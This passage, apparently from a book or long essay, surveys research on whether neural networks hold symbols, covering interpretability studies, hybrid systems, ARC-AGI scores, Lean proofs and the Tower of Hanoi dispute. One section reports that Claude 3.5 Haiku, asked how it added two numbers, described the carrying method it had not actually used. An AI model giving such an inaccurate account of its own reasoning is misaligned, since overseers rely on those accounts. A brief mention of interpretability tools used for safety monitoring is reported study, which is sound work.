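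A direction in a network's internal state can represent a bridge to any degree and could still work as a symbol. A bit in a computer is a voltage, which also varies continuously, but it counts as 0 or 1 because later circuits react in the same way to every voltage within a range. If pushing the state halfway along a direction gives an answer halfway between those given with no push and with the full push, the direction works like a dial. If the answer stays the same and then jumps, it works like a switch, as a bit does. Experiments that apply only the full push cannot tell the two apart.

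A direction for the bridge also represents only a concept. A variable must be able to take different values, so better candidates are states that stand for a role, such as "the first item in the list", whatever that item is.

### Probing and intervening

Probing means training a simple classifier to predict some property, such as whether a noun is the subject, from a network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may never use it.

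Researchers therefore intervene in the network. The main method is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another to see how the output changes. Qu and Gomes used it on the arithmetic problems. A common measure of the change uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. If the model favours "ball" over "moon" by 4 before the patch and favours "moon" by 2 afterwards, the effect is 2 − (−4) = 6. Researchers can also switch a component off (ablation) and see whether the model still gets the answer.

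Pavlick accepts that judging networks by their internal structure holds them to a higher standard than people, whose brains nobody can inspect so precisely. But it can distinguish a network that has the right structure from one that reaches the right answers by a shortcut.

### Copying names

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If "Victoria Okafor" appeared earlier and "Victoria" has just appeared again, an induction head raises the score of "Okafor" as the next token. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head then attends to the token marked "preceded by Victoria", which is "Okafor", and copies it.

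Induction heads copy whatever followed the current token when it appeared earlier in the text. They do this even with random tokens, so the process is close to the operation over variables that Marcus wanted. Olsson and colleagues found that the heads form early in training, just when models suddenly improve at learning in context, and that switching them off in small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, their evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability developed together.

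The best-known larger mechanism completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name. With everything outside the circuit disabled, the model kept 87% of its usual preference for the right name.

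The procedure can be written as a rule, and it works for names in general, but only when its test for repetition picks out the right name. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the model ranked the wrong name higher in more than 20% of cases, up from less than 1%. The extra sentence would hardly affect a person who knows what giving is. Griffiths and colleagues cite this circuit as an example of how easily such mechanisms break when the wording changes slightly.

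Some of the components that perform this task also serve others. In 2024 Jack Merullo and colleagues compared how a larger GPT-2 model performs this task with how it performs a quite different one, naming the colour of an object in a list, and found that 78% of the attention heads involved were the same. This resembles a programmer's reuse of subroutines, although nobody planned the reuse.

### A three-step procedure for abstract rules

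Induction heads match literal tokens. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a mechanism that works on roles. They gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, two examples of a pattern and the start of a third:

- ball moon ball
- fork tree fork
- lamp ship ...

The word that completes "lamp, ship" here is "lamp", because the pattern is ABA. If the pattern were ABB, it would be "ship". The model was right 95% of the time, and associations between words could not have helped it because the tokens were random. Marcus had used the same patterns in 1999, with made-up syllables, to argue that seven-month-old babies learn abstract rules.

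Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that act in turn. Heads in the early layers compare the last word of each example with the words before it and record its role ("same as the first") rather than the word itself ("ball"). At the end of the prompt, heads in the middle layers use these records to predict the role of the missing word. Late heads then find the word with that role in the unfinished example and output "lamp". In programming terms, this last step follows a pointer to its value.

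To separate roles from words, the researchers compared prompts such as "ball moon ball" and "moon ball ball". Both end in "ball", but the word has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the states of the first two groups of heads from one kind of prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer that the other pattern required. When the researchers switched off the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, the probability fell to zero only after almost all of them were off.

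The heads in the middle group differ from ordinary induction heads. Their scores on the two measures hardly correlated (r = 0.13). They matched much better (r = 0.82) with heads that Eric Todd and colleagues identified in 2023 as the source of function vectors, which are states that stand for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Todd and colleagues collected a function vector while a model read examples of the task, then added it to the model's activations on an input without examples. On six tasks, this raised the average accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, from 5.5% to 57.5%. The same vector works for many words and in several kinds of text, so it passes the tests of reuse and causal use fairly well.

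The three-step procedure is the strongest single piece of evidence for symbols inside a language model, but it is imperfect. The states that recorded roles also kept some information about the actual words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why models reason less well about unfamiliar or implausible content, as people do on Wason's card puzzle. They also ran the patching on only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the experiment doesn't explain the 5% of prompts it got wrong.

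### When training produces symbol-like states

One of the researchers, Taylor Webb, then asked what makes such mechanisms appear. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. To look for symbols, they calculated the average difference between the network's states for the two patterns at the third word, then added or subtracted it on new problems. Their "flip rate" was how often this switched the answer to the one the other pattern required.

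| Training data | Solves new problems of the same kind | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 examples | no | near 0% |
| At least 100,000 examples | yes | 100% |
| 100 different tokens, 2 rules | yes | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, 10 rules | yes | 95% |
| Tokens that always play the same role | yes | near 0% |

The last row allows a shortcut. If some tokens are always A and the others always B, the network only has to learn which is which. When an A token comes third, the network picks the A token in the new example. It scores nearly perfectly until the tokens swap roles, and then it fails. With a much larger vocabulary, the networks learned the rule anyway, probably because memorising the roles of thousands of tokens is harder than learning one relation.

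The networks trained on few tokens first solved the task using token statistics, and their flip rate rose only long after their scores had stopped improving. A researcher who tested them early would have concluded that they had no symbols, but would have reversed that conclusion after testing them again later.

More surprisingly, the architecture made little difference to flip rates. Transformers with altered attention reached 90% to 100%, and so did a plain network with no attention, though it took about twice as long to learn. This counts against the idea that language models get their symbol-like abilities from attention's resemblance to computer memory. It also fits the meta-learning results, in which varied training made an ordinary transformer generalise systematically.

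The flip rate shows only that the network holds a signal for which of two rules applies, that the signal does not depend on the words, and that later steps use it. A signal with two settings is much more limited than a variable that can hold any value. Li and Webb therefore added a task with sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Networks trained on varied data tagged each pair with an internal label, and swapping the labels made the network give the other person's attribute every time. This is closer to real variable binding. On the pattern task, however, the small networks developed only the first of the three steps found in Llama, and applied the rule by gradually rotating the state until the right word dominated.

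### Sentences as words in roles

McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks represent whole structures as the tensor products that Smolensky had designed by hand. They trained ten networks to reverse lists of letters. The first half of each network encoded the list as a single row of numbers, and the second half wrote out the reversed list from it. The researchers then fitted an equation that built this row from a pattern for each letter and a pattern for its position, and fed the result to the second half in place of the original. When the equation counted positions from both ends of the list, every network still reversed at least 99.98% of the lists without error.

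An equation that recorded which letters were present but not their positions did badly, except for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order does not matter. This makes the result more convincing, because the method did not find structure where none was needed.

The same approach gave close approximations for seven large language models. Editing a model's states by this scheme could also move a word to another role. After one such edit, a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". An equation fitted only to sentences where "scientist" was not the subject still worked on sentences where it was. So the models seem to combine words with roles in a regular way, which Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that networks would do, instead of storing each pairing separately.

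The method requires researchers to guess the roles in advance, and a successful equation may include distinctions that the network does not make. The method also describes the finished representation without explaining how the network builds it, or whether the network uses it as a tree of words when drawing a conclusion.

### Adding without carrying

Other networks reach right answers by procedures unlike those a symbolist would write. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer trained on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours do at 12. After training on about 30% of all possible pairs, it eventually got the rest right too. It had learned to represent numbers as rotations around a circle and to add them by combining the rotations.

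Adding 9 and 5 on a clock face shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Turning by both gives 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this sum. The right answer, 2, gets cos 0° = 1, but 3 is close behind with cos 30° = 0.87. Adding scores from a second hand that turns five times as fast widens the gap. On that hand, 3 is 150 degrees from the sum and scores −0.87, so its two scores cancel out. The combined score for 2 is now 2, and no other answer gets more than 1. The real network used five such speeds, and removing any one of them damaged its answers, while removing other speeds did not.

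The angle for a sum resembles a symbol in that it is the same whichever numbers produced the sum (7 + 7 also ends at two o'clock), and later steps use it. But it varies continuously, and the network has no digits, carrying or stored rule. The network is exact within its range but cannot handle numbers outside it, whereas the table for school addition works for numbers of any length.

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the correct sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

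The path for the last digit is fairly symbolic. It resembles one entry in the school table, and the researchers saw the same component at work in other settings, including predicting the year of a journal volume. The path for size is not symbolic at all. Its estimate has to be within about ten for the combination to work, which presumably gets harder as the numbers get longer. The model's explanation is also a reason not to treat written reasoning as a record of what happened inside.

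### Symbols in the problem but not in the machinery

The way Claude adds numbers illustrates the position that Griffiths and colleagues defend. Any good account of the model has to mention ordinary arithmetic, which defines the right answer, but the model reaches that answer by approximation and lookup. Griffiths and colleagues place logic and grammar at Marr's computational level, and they think minds may relate to them in the same way.

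Psychologists inferred symbols in the head from people's abilities to combine ideas, produce endless new sentences and learn quickly from little data. Griffiths and colleagues reply that networks now have all three abilities to a comparable degree when researchers judge them by the standards they apply to people. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found in no training sentence. The argument depends on how comparable the abilities are, and Griffiths and colleagues concede that gaps remain, including networks' sensitivity to misspellings and their need for enormous amounts of data.

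This argument leaves open the possibility that networks contain symbols. McCoy and Webb, who co-wrote the paper, have both published evidence of symbol-like structure in trained networks. In a paper with Yang, Webb suggests that Fodor and Pylyshyn may have been right that some form of symbol processing is necessary, and wrong only to doubt that networks would develop it. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere between networks that simply implement a symbolic system and networks that make symbols unnecessary. They argue that behaviour cannot settle the question, and that claims about symbols inside networks now need evidence of the kind described above.

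One objection is that these networks learned from data made by symbol users, so they are weak evidence that minds can do without symbols. Griffiths and colleagues accept most of this. They note that developers also use symbolic programs to check answers during training, and that the abilities in question appear only in networks trained on this kind of data. They take this as support for their view that symbolic systems matter because they define what the network has to approximate. Children also encounter such systems, especially at school, but they learn to talk without reading source code. Griffiths and colleagues consider it an open question whether a learner needs so much exposure.

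This answer is reasonable for an individual mind, but it explains less well where symbols came from, because people developed language and arithmetic without earlier examples to imitate. Li and Webb's experiments help only a little. Their networks developed symbol-like states from meaningless tokens, without seeing any human language, so such states do not require imitating human text. But a program generated every example from an explicit rule, so the networks still had rule-based examples to learn from.

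### How much of a network anyone understands

Nearly all the findings above concern short inputs with one right answer. The researchers who traced Claude's addition said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model writes a long proof. Researchers who start from symbolic hypotheses are also more likely to report symbols, and they may miss procedures that match no familiar idea.

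Two leading interpretability teams have scaled back their goals. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now puts more effort into safety work that should be useful within 18 months. It has had more success translating internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

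Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that reads out concepts from a network by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words. This probably makes the results more accurate, but it also makes the network look tidier than it is, so the results need care when used to judge how discrete its states are.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons for lack of space, partly because of a famous neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames that conclusion on the model's design and weak tools. After ordinary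 improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. If this holds generally, concepts inside networks are more discrete than they seemed. A neuron that responds to one thing is still only a candidate for a symbol, and researchers would have to find out whether the steps that use it work the same way whatever the content.

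## Combining networks with programs and proof checkers

A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines a trained network with explicit symbols, programs or logical checking, and each part handles some of the task. People can build such a system without settling whether the network itself contains symbols. The main designs differ in where in the system the symbols are.

| Design | What the network does | What the symbolic part does | Example |
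|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search | Suggests which step to try next | Carries out the steps and keeps track of the options | AlphaGeometry |
| Program writing | Writes a program | Runs it exactly as written | Agents that solve ARC puzzles in Python |
| Checked output | Proposes a complete answer | Accepts or rejects it | AlphaProof with the proof checker Lean |

Many systems mix these designs. An agent that writes a program will usually run it on known examples and rewrite it if the results are wrong, so the same interpreter both runs and tests the program. The designs handle a network's mistakes differently. A proof checker rejects bad proofs, so a network can make thousands of bad attempts and the only loss is time, whereas an interpreter runs a program whether or not it is correct.

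A language model that only writes text is not a hybrid in this sense, because nothing except the network operates on its tokens.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet's ARC puzzles allow the most direct comparison of these designs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which explains the thinking behind the puzzles, Chollet objected to judging a system by its skill at a task, because a developer can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what it starts with), its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get equal practice on tasks their developers could not foresee, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

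He defined the difficulty of generalising as

H(S given T) ÷ H(S),

where H is the length of the shortest program that produces something. T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice cases, and S is the shortest program that does well enough on new ones. H(S given T) is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S. If T already handles the new cases, the difficulty is zero, and if T is no help at all, it is close to one.

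The shortest program that fits the examples does not always generalise best. In one case Chollet describes, a learner sees two numbers, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule is that only positive numbers are "true", but the next number, −0.1, is also labelled "true". A longer program that stores both numbers and copies the label of the nearer one would get this right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from 0.15 and 0.65 away from −0.75.

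Nobody can calculate H exactly in general, so Chollet used the formula to guide the design of a test, not to compute scores. He concluded from the formula that the test should assume only core knowledge, such as objects and small numbers, give very few examples, and use a different rule for every task.

### One puzzle, and why blind search explodes

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a test now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new input and get every cell right. The test's grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. In the small invented puzzle below, each digit is the colour of one cell, 0 is the black background, and slashes separate the rows.

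| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 300 / 000 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 003 |
| Example 2 | 000 / 500 / 020 | 000 / 000 / 025 |
| Test | 600 / 004 / 000 | ? |

Both examples fit a rule in which coloured cells fall to the bottom and the grid then flips from left to right, so the answer to the test is 000 / 000 / 406. Turning the grid upside down would also explain the first example, but it would turn the second input into 020 / 005 / 000, which is wrong.

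Program synthesis means finding a computer program that reproduces given examples. A simple version starts with a library of operations, such as "drop" and "flip", and tries every combination. With 40 operations there are 40 one-step programs and 1,600 two-step ones, which a computer can test almost instantly. But there are 40⁴ = 2.56 million four-step programs and 40⁶ = 4.1 billion six-step ones. At 10,000 programs a second, testing the four-step programs takes about four minutes and the six-step ones nearly five days.

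*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes the protocol of the current contest, which allows 12 hours for 240 hidden puzzles, or three minutes each. Blind search at that speed would not finish even the four-step programs. Many operations also need settings, such as which colour to change, and these multiply the possibilities. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC methods, identifies the growth in possibilities beyond two or three steps as one of the main obstacles.

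A network can reduce the search. If it narrows the 40 operations to the five most likely at each step, only 5⁶ = 15,625 six-step programs remain, about 262,000 times fewer. But if the right operation is among those five 90% of the time, it will be there at all six steps only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and otherwise the search cannot succeed.

### ARC scores from 2020 to 2026

At first, the best results on ARC came from searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Icecuber used this method to win the first public contest in 2020, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives Icecuber's score as 17.0% on hidden puzzles from the original test. No deep-learning entry in the contest scored above 1%, and GPT-3 scored 0% when prompted directly.

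Networks caught up in 2024 by two routes. In induction, a network writes a program and an interpreter applies it to the test input. In transduction, the network predicts the output grid directly. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same data for both. They found that induction was better at exact calculation and at combining several ideas, while transduction was better at fuzzier visual judgements, as both sides of the old debate could have predicted.

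Transduction improved greatly with test-time training, in which the network keeps adjusting its weights using the examples in the puzzle it is solving. A team at MIT found that this made its networks six times as accurate.

Jeremy Berman, a software developer, took the inductive route. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he describes asking a language model for Python programs because a computer can run a program on the examples and check it, whereas nobody can check a predicted grid. The best programs became the starting point for the next round, and this method scored 53.6%. His 2025 *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* replaced Python with plain-English instructions and reached 79.6%. English can express rules that are awkward to code, but a model has to carry them out, so execution is no longer exact. Language models had also improved a great deal in between,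 so the switch to English probably explains only part of the gain.

By then Chollet's team had released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. All the leading systems failed on it. Icecuber fell from 17.0% to 1.6%, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 53.0% to 3.0%. Individual people average about 60% on the new puzzles, compared with 76% on the originals.

| When | System | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
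| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24.03% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a program that makes it check and revise | 54% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 come from the ARC Prize foundation's own table, *Results*. Contest entries face a stricter test than these commercial models because they run offline on four modest graphics chips. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the contest results of 4 December, in which Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and four teams passed the 85% target. All the winning systems are open source.

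Some of the rise may come from familiarity with the format. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour codes correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They took this as strong evidence that its training data included many ARC puzzles, but could not say how much this helped. The hidden puzzles were still new to the contest entries, so memorised answers cannot explain scores above 90%. *PotARCin* (2026) sets out to test a narrower worry, whether a model that solves a puzzle has a rule it can reuse on close variants.

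### Search, networks and program-writing agents compared

Three kinds of system from 2026 show how far each approach goes on ARC-AGI-2.

| System | Main ingredients | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Hand-written operations and search, no network | 13.33% | Published set |
| AlexNot with the 2025 winner | The same, plus a trained network | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard |
| Network with 76 million weights | Training from scratch | 35.69% | Contest leaderboard |
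| Frieder's agents | Language model that writes and tests programs | 87.22% | Contest leaderboard |

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot. The system selects the programs that compress the examples best, meaning short programs that leave few errors to correct. It improves candidate programs by evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds of processor time and costs $0.000035, and a person can read every step of the system's reasoning.

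A score of 13.33% is 16 puzzles out of 120. That is good for a system with no network, and far above Icecuber's 1.6%, though the two scores are from different sets. Case and Danger argue that the combined score shows neural and symbolic methods are better together than either alone, and they do not want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI. The size of the gain is uncertain because the 2025 winner's 24.03% was on another hidden set.

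Faisal does not explain how the 76-million-weight network works, but several smaller networks share its basic idea. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer for an hour and a half on the practice puzzles and on the examples from the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The network learned a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, which let it share ideas between puzzles while treating each rule separately. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Another design passes its draft answer back through the same tiny network up to 16 times to improve it, and a version in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Compared with 7% and 8.3%, 35.69% is a large advance for a network that started from random weights. The designers gave these networks no library of operations, but they did choose the practice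 puzzles.

The agents in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) run on an open language model with 176 billion weights, about 2,300 times as many. Several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another inspects their solutions and revises the outputs. Program writing alone cannot explain the gap between 87% and the other scores, because the language model was also trained on an enormous amount of text and code. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices.

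### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and a list of legal actions, and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with a human baseline, which comes from tests with about 500 members of the public.

GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on the hidden games, which was the record until Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% later in July. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize had studied 160 runs by two earlier models that scored below 1%. In some runs, the model identified what an action did in one place but never worked out the general rule. In others, it wrongly applied ideas from a familiar game, or finished an early level without learning anything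 that helped on the next.

By September scores were far higher. They depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the other, according to Faisal. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

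These harnesses differ in memory, not in symbolic machinery. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a large gain for GPT-5.6 from keeping its reasoning and condensing its history. Other harnesses add symbolic machinery. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games alone and 85.1% in a framework where it wrote programs to simulate each game and predicted the result of every batch of moves. Since memory alone tripled OpenAI's scores, the programs probably account for only part of that gain.

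*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) separated these effects more carefully. All the agents could run Python. The basic version had to keep a written description of the game. Later versions added, in turn, a runnable simulation, instructions to simplify it, and a check that it reproduced every recorded screen exactly. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games.

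| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | With simulation | With simplification | With exact checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Exact checking always scored highest, but by only 2 points with the strongest model. Changing the model and its effort raised the basic version's score by 38 points. Requiring a simulation without any checks lowered the score in three of the four rows, perhaps because a wrong simulation misleads the agent. Each game was played only once per setting, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the basic version finished every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. However, these games were public and came out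 before that model.

Strong models also invent their own symbols. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its notes on each game in a compact code, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position, load and direction. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra built a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for moving guards.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

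Mathematics suits hybrid systems because their symbolic part can be exactly right. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, proves theorems in plane geometry. A symbolic engine uses fixed rules to derive everything that follows from a diagram. If this doesn't prove the theorem, a network suggests adding a point or a line, and the engine runs again.

Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and the engine must prove that the angles at B and C are equal. It makes no progress until the network suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. The engine can check this proof, but it has no rule for choosing D because infinitely many points could be added to the diagram.

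The engine solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems alone, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the network. An average gold medallist solves about 26. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues combined the engine with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 21 without a network. This reduced the network's lead over the best purely symbolic system from seven problems to four.

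AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works on algebra and number theory. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which each proof is code and a small program called the kernel checks every step. AlphaProof learned by trial and reward, much as AlphaZero learned Go, but its reward depended on whether Lean accepted the proof. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry's successor solved a fourth, which together reached the silver-medal standard. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

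### What a proof checker guarantees

By 2026 AI systems were proving research results. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45% came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog on formal mathematics. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a mistaken sign, the kind of error a proof checker catches. The same month OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard some problems are to solve even approximately, along with a version in Lean.

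If Lean accepts a proof, however long, the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms, so nobody has to trust the person or network that wrote it. The risk of a fault in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, is tiny because the kernel is small and many people have examined it. Authors can add new axioms, so it is also worth checking which ones a proof uses, and Lean can list them.

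Lean checks that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement is the one people meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and the claim that a − b + b = a fails when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side comes to 3. Omitting a condition is an even easier mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive natural numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Without the word "positive", a machine can refute it in one line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

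In late 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a valid Lean proof of a problem by Paul Erdős, but the statement it proved was much easier than the intended one. Erdős had left out a condition in some of his papers, and without that condition the problem follows from a known result.

Checking a statement is still far less work than checking a proof. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines in Lean's library, plus the definitions behind it. The Unique Games Conjecture needs formal definitions of computation and difficulty, so a reader has more to check.

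### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by some of the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic, argued that language models cannot carry out long procedures. It tested reasoning models on puzzles whose length could be controlled. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs and 1,023 for ten.

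The models solved small versions and failed almost completely at around ten discs. Supplying the solution method in the prompt did not help much. The researchers saw this as a sign that the models do not reason in a general way, and Marcus wrote about it under the title *A knockout blow for LLMs?*

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at a charitable foundation, replied with a short comment that listed Claude as a co-author. He noted that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river in a three-person boat, have no solution, so the models were marked down for not solving them. He also thought that the list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi would exceed the models' output limits. When he asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one.

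The output limit explains less of the models' failure than Lawsen suggested. At roughly ten tokens per move, ten discs need about 10,000 tokens, well below the models' limit of 64,000, which matters only from about 13 discs. Small errors explain more of the failure because they accumulate over many moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish eight discs 77% of the time but ten discs only 36% of the time. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the tests in 2025. The models still had trouble at about eight discs, but they solved river-crossing puzzles with over 100 pairs of travellers when the puzzles were solvable.

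The program for the Tower of Hanoi is short. To move n discs, it moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the n − 1 back on top. Models have been trained on many textbook copies of it, so writing it is weak evidence that they can discover a method, but good evidence that they can pick a suitable one and leave the execution to a computer, as a sensible person would. Marcus answered that people's trouble with long puzzles does not excuse the models' failures, because ordinary software has solved such puzzles for decades and machines should be at least as reliable.

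Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They used a fresh call to a small language model for each move, and an ordinary program repeated the question until one answer led by three votes. If each call independently has a 0.2% chance of error, this voting reduces the error rate to about eight per billion moves. Although the network chose every move, hand-written software divided the work and counted the votes, so the result doesn't show that a network can solve the puzzle alone.

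### Whether hybrids vindicate Marcus

In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that companies that had dismissed symbols were now improving their models by attaching code interpreters. Belle and Marcus make the wider case for such combinations. Marcus has a point, since the best contest systems now write programs, and mathematicians trust many AI proofs because a symbolic checker has accepted them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had compared spending on symbolic methods to investing in petrol engines in the age of electric cars.

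Connectionists can reply that these successes come mainly from the network. Python and Lean existed long before them and solved none of the problems alone. Newell and Simon described problem solving as generating candidates and testing them, and Lean only does the testing. On ARC-AGI-2, search with hand-written operations reached 13%, while agents led by a large network reached 87%. Rodionov's agents gained far more from a better model than from a better symbolic framework. Astra reached 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning but gave it no symbolic engine. AlphaGeometry is the main exception, since symbolic methods without a network came close to its performance.

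The dispute also depends on what counts as vindication. If any model with a calculator is a hybrid, then nearly every commercial system is one, and the claim of vindication is true but offers little guidance for building new systems. Marcus's older, more specific proposal was that designers should build operations over variables into the learner itself. The networks in these systems are mostly ordinary transformers that learned from text to write programs and proofs. Their success supports combining networks with symbolic tools, but gives little support to building symbolic operations into the networks. Sutton could also cite this success, since his essay recommended search and learning.

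How much the symbolic part improves robustness depends on whether anyone can write down a test of success. The proofs that Lean accepts from a network are almost never wrong, even if the network often is, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct. ARC's examples are a weaker test, since a program may reproduce all of them and still fail on the next grid. Nobody has a complete test for medical advice, and a checker that verified only the logic would have accepted MYCIN's advice on cholera, which followed correctly from its rules.

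## Mind, brain or body: what AI has copied from living things

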